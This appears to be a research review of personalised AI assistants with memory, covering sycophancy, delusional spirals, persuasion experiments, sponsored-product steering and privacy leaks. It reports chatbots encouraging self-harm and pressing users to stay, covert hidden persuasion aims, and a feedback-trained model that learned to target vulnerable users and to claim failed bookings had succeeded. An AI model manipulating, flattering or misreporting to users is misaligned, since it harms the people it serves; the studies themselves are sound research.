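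Separately, people were randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and to talk to a model with or without summaries of earlier conversations. The table compares the effects of the model's manner and memory, in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking, compared with relationship-avoiding | With memory, compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | no significant effect |
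| How likeable it was | +5.4 | no significant effect |
| How helpful it was | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Whether it seemed more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| Whether AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |

Memory had some effect on how people saw the assistant, but the assistant's manner had more. Where memory had no effect, this wasn't because people overlooked it. When asked whether the assistant seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose assistant had memory averaged 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose assistant didn't.

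A relationship-seeking manner also increased signs of attachment. People were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Over the month, some people liked the assistant less but missed it more, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking assistant rather than a relationship-avoiding one.

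The model in Kirk and colleagues' trial became more sycophantic as its manner became warmer. In a separate test, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a setting slightly colder than any in the trial to 88.6% at a setting slightly warmer than any in the trial. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of flattery on users' attachment from the effect of jokes and claims of feeling.

The trial also shows that people easily confuse an assistant's personality with personalisation. Among people whose assistant had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember them. So if Hanne feels that an assistant knows her, she may just be responding to its friendliness.

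Neither the assistant's manner nor its memory had a detectable effect on people's emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed politics. Judging by a separate group who had only one conversation, this difference came from a small improvement in the politics group, so people who discussed personal matters may have missed out on a benefit more than they were directly harmed.

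Together, the two trials make it unlikely that simply remembering past chats has a large effect on the average user within a month. They are weaker evidence about current products, which can draw on years of email or on traits the user never stated, because Akbulut and colleagues told their model not to speculate about users beyond the information supplied. The trials also mainly measured people's reactions, and didn't establish whether memory had made the answers more sycophantic. If memory does make a commercial product more sycophantic, as some of the tests on models suggest, it could still affect users in that way.

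Both trials used conversations about relationships or politics, where stored facts may help less than with practical requests, so the results do not show that memory is useless.

### Effects that come with repeated use

Some changes appeared whether or not the assistant remembered anything. In all three groups of Akbulut and colleagues' study, people felt closer to the assistant with each session and rated it as more competent and useful. By the end, they also found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI or look to it for friendship. Without the other two groups for comparison, all these changes in the memory group might have been attributed to memory.

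But everyone in that study used an assistant, so it isn't certain that the conversations caused the changes. Participants may have grown used to the questions, and about one in ten dropped out, perhaps including some who liked the assistant least.

Evidence from the longer trials is mixed. With daily use, Kirk and colleagues' participants became sadder each week about the conversations ending, but they also felt less understood. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood over three weeks, even by the neutral assistant. The results may differ because the two teams used different models and half of the British participants were arguing about policy.

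The studies also differ on whether an appealing manner loses its effect over time. In the British trial, the relationship-seeking assistant was 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people rated the flattering assistant as more helpful and understanding throughout. People may tire of an assistant's jokes and claims of feeling sooner than they tire of agreement. If so, a company that waited a month before asking for ratings would reduce the effect of a friendly manner on those ratings, but not the effect of flattery.

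### Delusional spirals

Some users have come to much more serious harm. In what researchers call a delusional spiral, a person and a chatbot build up a false belief over many messages, for example that the user has discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious AI. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Because this figure counts only reported cases, it doesn't show how common such spirals are among all users.

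The paper also sets out a mathematical model in which sycophancy can cause a spiral even if the user reasons well and the chatbot tells no lies. An invented example gives the basic idea. Suppose Hanne thinks there is a 10% chance that her colleagues are plotting to have her dismissed, which is odds of 1 to 9. Her assistant can read her email, and it mentions five true facts that fit her suspicion, such as a meeting to which nobody invited her. If each fact is twice as likely with a plot as without one, and she takes the five as a fair sample, her odds become

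$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^5 = \frac{32}{9}$$

The assistant's one-sided facts raise the user's probability from 10% to about 78%. Five equally strong facts on the other side would have brought it back to 10%, but a sycophantic assistant leaves them out. Requiring the assistant to say only true things wouldn't help her, because it could still omit those facts.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on the chats of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, one of whom died by suicide. Some users sent in their own chats, and other chats came through the Human Line Project. The collection contains 391,562 messages, most of them with GPT-4o.

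A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, and its labels matched the human majority in about 78% of the checks. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with some mark of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures are less alarming than they sound, because the category includes summaries of what the user had just said, which a good listener might also give.

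The chatbots often failed users in a crisis. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which they did in 69 messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. They also encouraged some users who talked of violence against others. The paper mostly says this happened in a third of cases, but one passage gives 17%.

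Logs like these record what a chatbot said and in what order. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already deeply involved may also have been more likely to send and receive them. The 19 users also came forward because something had gone wrong, and the study has no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots without harm.

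The logs are even less useful for judging whether memory is a cause. None of the study's 28 categories covers memory, many of the logs are incomplete, and the study doesn't compare users who had memory on with users who had it off. The logs do show that continuity mattered to some users, who devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One pasted the same text into many conversations to restore its personality. A memory feature would make this easier, but these users could do much of it without one.

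Other studies give some reason to suspect that carrying old conversations forward can do harm. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current models parts of the chat histories of 18 affected users and examined how the models continued them. Several behaviours associated with spirals became more common as the history grew longer. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages was the strongest influence sustaining delusional content, stronger than its tendency to mirror the user.

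These studies concern long conversations, but a memory feature usually carries only a selection or summary into a new chat. If it keeps the chatbot's grand claims, the new chat may begin where the old one stopped. If it keeps only what the user said, as Mem0's notes did, the chatbot has fewer of its own claims to stay consistent with, but its objections are lost too. The most direct test would be to replay the same histories with and without the notes the product had stored at the time. Outsiders would need the companies' help to do this on a large scale. Moore and colleagues have asked companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

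## Does knowing the user make an assistant better at manipulating them?

An assistant may have aims beyond pleasing its user, such as selling a product or changing a vote, and personal information could help it succeed. In most experiments so far, AI models have persuaded people even without personal information, and adding it has made little difference. But most of these experiments gave the model only a few facts from a questionnaire, so they are weak evidence about an assistant with years of memories.

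### When tailoring becomes manipulation

An assistant that knows its user can pick the argument, the moment and the emotional appeal most likely to work on that person. Suppose Hanne's assistant is trying to persuade her to get a flu vaccination. It could point out that she would have nobody to cook for her if she fell ill. That is good communication, because the argument is true and relevant to her decision. Frightening her late at night, when she tends to look for reassurance, would be manipulation even if the vaccination is good for her.

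A rough test is whether the influence would still work if Hanne found out how the assistant chose it. She would probably not mind learning that the assistant based its argument on her cooking habits, but she might well resent how it chose the timing. The test is imperfect because people sometimes resent good advice too.

Tailoring can also help people think. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory for a particular reason needs an answer to that reason. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which tailored conversations with an AI reduced such beliefs by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months.

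Some developers are already building memory for persuasion. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for selling insurance that records each customer persona's trust, price sensitivity and readiness to decide. It also tracks how much logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals have swayed that persona. Before replying, the sales agent retrieves the eight most relevant lessons from earlier conversations. These records could lead to clearer explanations for a customer who responds to logic, but they also give the agent a reason to use emotional appeals on a customer who responds to those, whether or not the appeals have anything to do with the policy.

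### How much personal data adds

The clearest gains come from advertisements. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had OpenAI's models write messages for particular personalities, such as an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Matching the message to the person had the expected effect in 30 of 33 tests, run on a total of 1,788 people, and the effect was statistically significant in 20.

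In their last study, ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose personalities the researchers had measured months earlier. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For a pair of Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant.

None of these studies measured actual purchases. In many of the tests, people compared an ad written for their own personality with one written for the opposite, so their preference may have come more from disliking the mismatched ad than from liking the matched one. When each person saw only one version, matching raised the ratings but had no significant effect on how much people said they would pay. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a 2024 paper by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, also found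 that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their personality, but it too relied on ratings of the ads.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4, and measured how their opinions changed. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's side were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have the facts. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The facts did not make human debaters detectably more persuasive.

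The 81% figure combines the effect of debating an AI with the effect of the personal facts. To isolate the facts, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without them:

$$\frac{1.81}{1.22} \approx 1.49$$

The facts therefore raised the odds by about 49%. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in a September 2026 *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The data are compatible with anything from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase in the odds. GPT-4 with personal facts still outperformed human debaters, but the study no longer establishes that the facts made it more persuasive.

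*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study, so it could detect small effects. It had 19 models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and it used personal data in three ways. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Others had extra training on conversations that included such information and nine more facts about each person. In the third method, a reward model used all this information to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies.

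On average, personalisation shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. The average persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of that. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

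The information-heavy approach also reduced the share of accurate claims made by the newer GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. A model can therefore mislead people effectively without knowing anything about them.

Tailoring an assistant's arguments to the user made them less persuasive in one experiment. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood barriers in an invented city. People read the experts' recommendation, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Some assistants used analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and some were warm, with praise and emojis. The assistant that did neither reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Combining the two had a larger effect than using either alone, but no larger than that of the plain assistant. In every group, most people who had approved the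 budget rejected it after the conversation.

| Experiment | What the AI knew | Comparison | Effect of the personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads for a weekend in Rome, 297 people | One personality trait | A generic ad | +0.43 on a 7-point rating, +$117 in willingness to pay |
| Debates, 900 people | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds of persuasion +49%, not significant |
| Political conversations, 76,977 people | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with demographic facts | The same kinds of model without the data | +0.43 on a 100-point scale |
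| Flood barrier budget, 407 people | Job or studies, and hobbies | A plain, untailored assistant | Smaller loss of confidence in the experts |

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every chatbot tailored its answers. A later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment also gave some people untailored answers, and the difference between the two groups was not significant.

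The choice of outcome also matters, because people can like a message or trust its source without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on whether they gave to charity. In Matz and colleagues' work, the results were strongest for ratings and weaker for willingness to pay.

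Researchers also disagree about which information is useful. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages to people's demographics did not make the messages more persuasive. Teeny and Matz objected that simple demographics were too crude and that richer psychological traits would work better. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) argues that demographics shape political views and are the data campaigns have. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result did not rule out gains from better data or newer models.

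Richer data can't be the whole explanation. In Salvi and colleagues' study, the debaters had only demographic data about their opponents, yet the estimated gain from personalisation was large, though uncertain. In Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study, participants had explained their opinions in their own words, and the gain was small. Another possibility is that a profile adds less to a conversation than to an advertisement, which can't respond to objections. If Hanne says that a policy would cost too much, even a model that knows nothing else about her can address the cost.

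Models may also be so persuasive already that personal data adds little. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, though results varied widely. By June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had reported that AI beat elite debaters, a group that included four world champions.

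### Eight weeks with real memories

In the experiment closest to everyday use, from November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). They asked participants who already used an AI to have it summarise their preferences and instructions, then imported the summary into the new assistant. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

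For one group, the assistant began covertly arguing against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. One of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

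The covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would move about 1% of voters and the open conversation about 21%.

The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. By the end, 60% had seen a mention. Even if the whole effect came from them, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations in that group. Covert persuasion can work when the conversation does reach the right subject. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with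 the same assistant, a hidden instruction to present it favourably moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

This result is reassuring about politics, at least for subjects people rarely raise with an assistant. It is weaker evidence about the effect of personal knowledge, because all three groups used an assistant with the same import feature. The experiment compared assistants with and without a hidden aim, and did not test whether the imported memories made that aim easier to achieve.

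### Steering people towards sponsored products

A shopper who asks an assistant what to buy immediately gives it a chance to influence the choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a shopper choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, people who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows their average accuracy, with people who noticed no bias scored as zero.

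| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

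Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to sell. OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. If that remains true, ChatGPT's ads are more like the second row than the third.

The chatbots persuaded shoppers largely by playing down the other books, either attaching more caveats to them or describing them flatly. They also tailored their pitch to the shopper more often for sponsored books than for others, by 65 percentage points. Shoppers chose sponsored books more often in conversations with more tailoring. But the study left the tailoring to the chatbot, so shoppers who revealed more about their tastes may have been easier to convince anyway. The tailoring also drew on a single session, and the study did not compare shoppers with and without a stored profile.

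People could keep their book or take a dollar instead. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, and most people did stick with their choice, but the drop amounts to roughly one in seven of those who had first kept the book.

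The labels and warning had no significant effect on what people chose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent did reduce persuasion in conversations about policy. A "Sponsored" label identifies the product but does not help a shopper see why the chatbot now describes the other products less favourably.

An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. In a simulation, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a shopping agent that asked a question before a model chose a product. The model picked the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases after a neutral question, and in 70% after a question designed to favour the sponsor. All 12 changed choices were worse for the simulated shopper. If a sponsor's blender is unusually quiet but breaks easily, an assistant could ask Hanne how much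 noise bothers her and never ask how long she expects a blender to last. Her answer would be accurate, but a profile built from such answers would make her seem to care about whatever features sponsors wanted to promote. The simulation involved no real shoppers, so it can't show how often such questions would sway people.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

Some apps use emotional pressure without knowing much about the user. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six such apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then said it was leaving.

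The researchers counted replies that made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or otherwise pressed them to stay. PolyBuzz did this in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's 37% average leaves out Flourish; the average across all six apps would be 31%.

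To see whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds rather than 16. All five tactics tested kept people talking longer than the ordinary farewell did.

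Curiosity kept people writing when the chatbot hinted at something more, while anger led people to write back and object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. The chatbot's replies fit the definition of manipulation well, because they exploited curiosity and politeness to override a decision the person had already made. These tactics can also hurt the company, since in another experiment they made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

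The apps did this after four exchanges on a new account or in a fresh chat, so memory can't have been the cause. But memory could make the appeals more specific. A companion that remembered Hanne's divorce could tell her, "I thought you, of all people, would understand how it feels when someone leaves."

### Learning to single out vulnerable users

A model can learn to manipulate users without being instructed to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but 2% gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour.

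The model learned to give most users appropriate advice but to encourage the susceptible minority, whom it identified from details in their background. At first those details described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot. But the result held when the researchers removed such descriptions and let other details distinguish the groups.

Targeting lets a model get approval from both groups. Suppose that encouraging drug use earns a thumbs-up from the 2% and a thumbs-down from everyone else. A model that treats everyone alike gets the most approval by giving sensible advice, even though it loses the approval of the 2%. If it can tell users apart, it gets more by giving each group what that group rewards. A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can't adapt to their weaknesses in this way. An assistant with a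 memory or profile does have information about the person rating it.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this behaviour. If a model gives harmful advice to all of the 2% and to nobody else, its overall rate of harmful advice is only 2%. A tester who tries it on 50 randomly chosen users would meet none of the vulnerable ones with probability

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

This model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved manipulative models' test scores but did little to reduce their harmful behaviour. Using a second model to screen out bad conversations before training helped in some settings. But in a simulated booking service, where the model had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, training on the screened conversations taught it to talk users out of booking instead.

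Williams and colleagues simulated the users and decided in advance which of them would reward bad advice, so the experiment shows that targeting can emerge, but not how often it does in commercial training. A real case followed with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which OpenAI suspected that user ratings had contributed to harmful flattery. The update seems to have made the model flatter users generally, and neither of OpenAI's accounts describes it as singling out vulnerable people. Because such targeting can be hard to detect, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

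### The experiment that is missing

Nobody has yet published a long-term test of whether real knowledge of a user helps an assistant pursue an aim that conflicts with the user's interests. Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial varied what the assistant knew but gave it no such aim, while Velez and colleagues gave an assistant a hidden aim but did not vary what it knew.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants completed a questionnaire about their morals, aspirations and personality, then sought everyday advice from an AI that could have a hidden incentive. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes. Participants' beliefs moved by almost 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction, but the standardised effect was small (about 0.17 in the version that used Gemini). A questionnaire also can't capture what an assistant might learn from months of personal conversations.

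A better test would assign people to one of four assistants, with or without their real memories and with or without a hidden sales target. If $s$ is the share of people who choose the sponsor's product, the contribution of memory to the steering is

$$(s_{\text{memory, target}} - s_{\text{memory, no target}}) - (s_{\text{no memory, target}} - s_{\text{no memory, no target}})$$

Suppose that the sales target raises the sponsor's share from 20% to 45% without memory, and from 25% to 60% with memory. The target's effect is then 10 percentage points larger with memory (35 minus 25). Comparing the increases rather than the final shares matters because an assistant that knows its users may sell more of a product simply by recommending it to people who would like it.

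Velez and colleagues have shown that outsiders could run much of this test, since people were willing to bring their own AI's summary to a research platform and use it for three months. Steering someone to the wrong product would do little harm if the products were cheap, such as e-books. Testing whether an assistant can exploit loneliness or addiction would be much harder to justify, which is partly why Williams and colleagues used simulated users.

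## What private information does a personalised assistant collect and reveal?

Most of the persuasion experiments gave an assistant a few facts about each person. Commercial assistants can collect far more in ordinary use, often without the user asking them to. In a study of real ChatGPT memories, about a third of the users had memories that included health information. Tests have also found that models put remembered facts into messages where they don't belong. To delete such a fact, a user may have to find several copies of it.

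### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

European data protection law (the GDPR) lets people request a copy of the data a company holds on them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the copies that 80 regular ChatGPT users had requested and donated. The files record each time ChatGPT used its "bio" tool to save a memory, so the researchers could match every memory to the message just before it. They found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 people, an average of about 32 each. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it did so after roughly one message in eleven.

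Users had asked for only 4% of these memories, and ChatGPT created the other 96% unasked. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they would have missed requests phrased differently, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". But even if they missed half of all requests, ChatGPT would have created about 92% of the memories unasked. OpenAI's documentation allowed ChatGPT to save details unasked if they might be useful later.

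| What the memories contained | Share of memories | Share of users with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Health information | about 4% | 35% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

According to the same documentation, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. About 144 memories contained specially protected data, but users had requested only 84 memories in total, so ChatGPT must have saved some of the sensitive ones without being asked. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling. On personal data, it agreed with the researchers 74% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time.

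The figure for psychological information sounds more alarming than it should because nearly three-quarters of those memories recorded a desire, defined to include any preference or goal. A liking for short answers would probably count. Other memories were intimate. One recorded that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that marijuana helped the user slow down.

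Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said, but this figure measures overlap in wording. On average, 84% of a memory's words also appeared somewhere in the user's earlier messages or memories, and in a long history many words will match by chance. In a more informative check, GPT-4o compared the memories with the users' histories. It judged that users had stated 77% of the memories, in the same or different words, that another 14% followed logically from what users had said, and that 9% had weak support or none, which is about three doubtful memories per user. For example, after one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the 9% may be correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

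The sample was small and unusual. The participants came from a website for paid research, mostly lived in the US or Europe, and had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations each. Nearly three-quarters were men. People with embarrassing chats may have been less willing to donate them, which would make the study understate how much sensitive material ChatGPT saves. ChatGPT probably saves fewer memories about casual users than about these participants. The study covers only saved memories, but ChatGPT now builds summaries from whole chat histories.

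### A warning before the message is sent

The same researchers propose a tool called Attribution Shield, which checks a message before the user sends it. It predicts what memory ChatGPT would create from it, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a more neutral wording. For "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", it might suggest "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

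The team used three openly available models to predict the memories, giving them examples from five users. They judged about four in five of the predictions they checked to be very similar to the real memory. They then tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated the new wording as less revealing in 94% or 100% of cases, depending on the version of the tool, and the researchers judged ChatGPT's answers still useful in 87% or 91%.

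These results are promising, but the test was very small. It compared the wording of the messages and the quality of the answers, and did not check what ChatGPT saved afterwards. The tool also has a drawback for anyone who wants personalisation. If Hanne asks which snacks are safe for "someone with a peanut allergy", she gets a good answer, but the assistant may include peanuts in her next recipe because she has not said the allergy is hers.

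### Four ways for information to get out

An assistant can infer things its user never said. Suppose Hanne asks how long notice periods usually last, what flats cost in another city and how to shorten her CV. None of these messages mentions leaving her job, but together they suggest she is considering it, and a summary of her chats could record it as a plan. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a test for private information that emerges this way across several sessions.

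Information can also cross from one setting to another. In Joshi's example, a medical disclosure in one chat carries over into another chat about a work email and reveals a disability to an employer.

Company staff, courts or a thief with a stolen password may gain access to the assistant or to the company's records. The assistant's memory makes private information easier to find. Someone who borrows Hanne's tablet doesn't need to read months of chats, because they can ask the assistant to list everything it has stored about her.

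Finally, an agent acting for the user can pass details to third parties. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen imagines an agent that negotiates with a life insurer for someone who has also used it to interpret blood tests. The insurer is entitled to some medical facts, but the agent might reveal others, and the user might never see the messages.

Loomba and Leong (2026) warn in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that attackers may also try to plant false information or instructions in an assistant's memory.

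### Do models keep facts in the right setting?

Under contextual integrity, a model with a memory has to work out which facts suit each recipient. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) built a test of this at Meta, called *CIMemories*. They invented ten people, with an average of 147 facts each about their health, money, relationships and other matters. Models then wrote messages for these people, such as a loan application to a bank or a description of symptoms to a hospital. In a typical task, about 7 facts were necessary and 84 were inappropriate. The researchers didn't score the other facts because it was debatable whether they belonged.

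Each model did every task five times. A fact counts as leaked if the model revealed it even once in a message where it didn't belong. The last column is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
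| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The 25% for GPT-5 is the share of a person's facts that had reached at least one wrong recipient after about 200 messages, not the share of messages that leaked something. The figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running each task five times would have raised it to about 40% if every fact had been equally likely to leak and the attempts had been independent. The actual figure was lower because some facts leaked repeatedly, but it was still well above 9.6%, so repeating the same request often exposed something new.

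Some of the leaks would embarrass or harm the user. In a message to a landlord about the terms of a lease, a model revealed that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. Other messages disclosed the court file number of the user's divorce to a company's HR department and a withheld bonus to a hospital emergency room. Models were better at choosing the right subject than at choosing the right details within it. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14% of those it didn't need.

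Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that models tend to protect privacy by withholding useful information. GPT-4o fits this description, but GPT-5 leaked less than four of the other models did and included more of the necessary facts. The trade-off was clearer when the researchers told GPT-5 to put privacy first, as it then shared less of everything, including what the recipient needed. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering reduced leaks with almost no loss of useful information.

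Leaks also became more common as the researchers added unsuitable facts to a person's memory, while the messages included the same share of necessary facts. Long-standing users may therefore face a greater risk than new ones.

The test counted a leak only if the message stated the fact in full, so it did not record hints. But the prompt also followed a ChatGPT template that told the model to consider the memories in its response, which may have encouraged it to use them. People can also read a draft before they send it, and Hanne would probably notice a court file number, but she would not have that chance if an agent sent the message itself.

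It is also debatable who should decide what is appropriate. GPT-5 provided the labels by imitating people with strong, moderate and weak concerns about privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This excludes many borderline cases, but GPT-5 may have an advantage when it is tested on its own labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels are missing from the published data, which would make the results hard to reproduce, and uses PersistBench for its own experiments instead.

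A later paper, *Privacy Collapse* (2026), used the same test and found that extra training for helpfulness can make a model worse at judging which memories to share. In its example, a model mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines preferences, which can also be out of place in a message to someone else. For example, if Hanne likes jokes in her recipes, she probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office.

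*PiSAs* (2026) tested systems in which agents serve several users at once, including some that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than those in the table. Such systems can leak private information by sending a fact that should not be shared or by storing it where the wrong user's agent can read it. The amount they leaked depended on the model, the system's design and the task, so a good score on one task is weak evidence of a good score on another.

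### People who can read the chats

Leaked documents show that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. One purpose of the work is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, so an effort to reduce sycophancy adds to the privacy risk.

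Personalisation makes it harder to keep these conversations anonymous. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), reviewers can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes indicates where the person may live and what they have used ChatGPT for. Hanne's question about the office picnic reveals almost nothing about her on its own, but a reviewer who knew her might recognise her if the summary included her town, her job and her divorce.

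Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic told 404 Media that it does so for users who switch the setting on, after removing account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Meta confirmed to Fortune in 2025 that contractors on its personalisation projects may see certain personal information.

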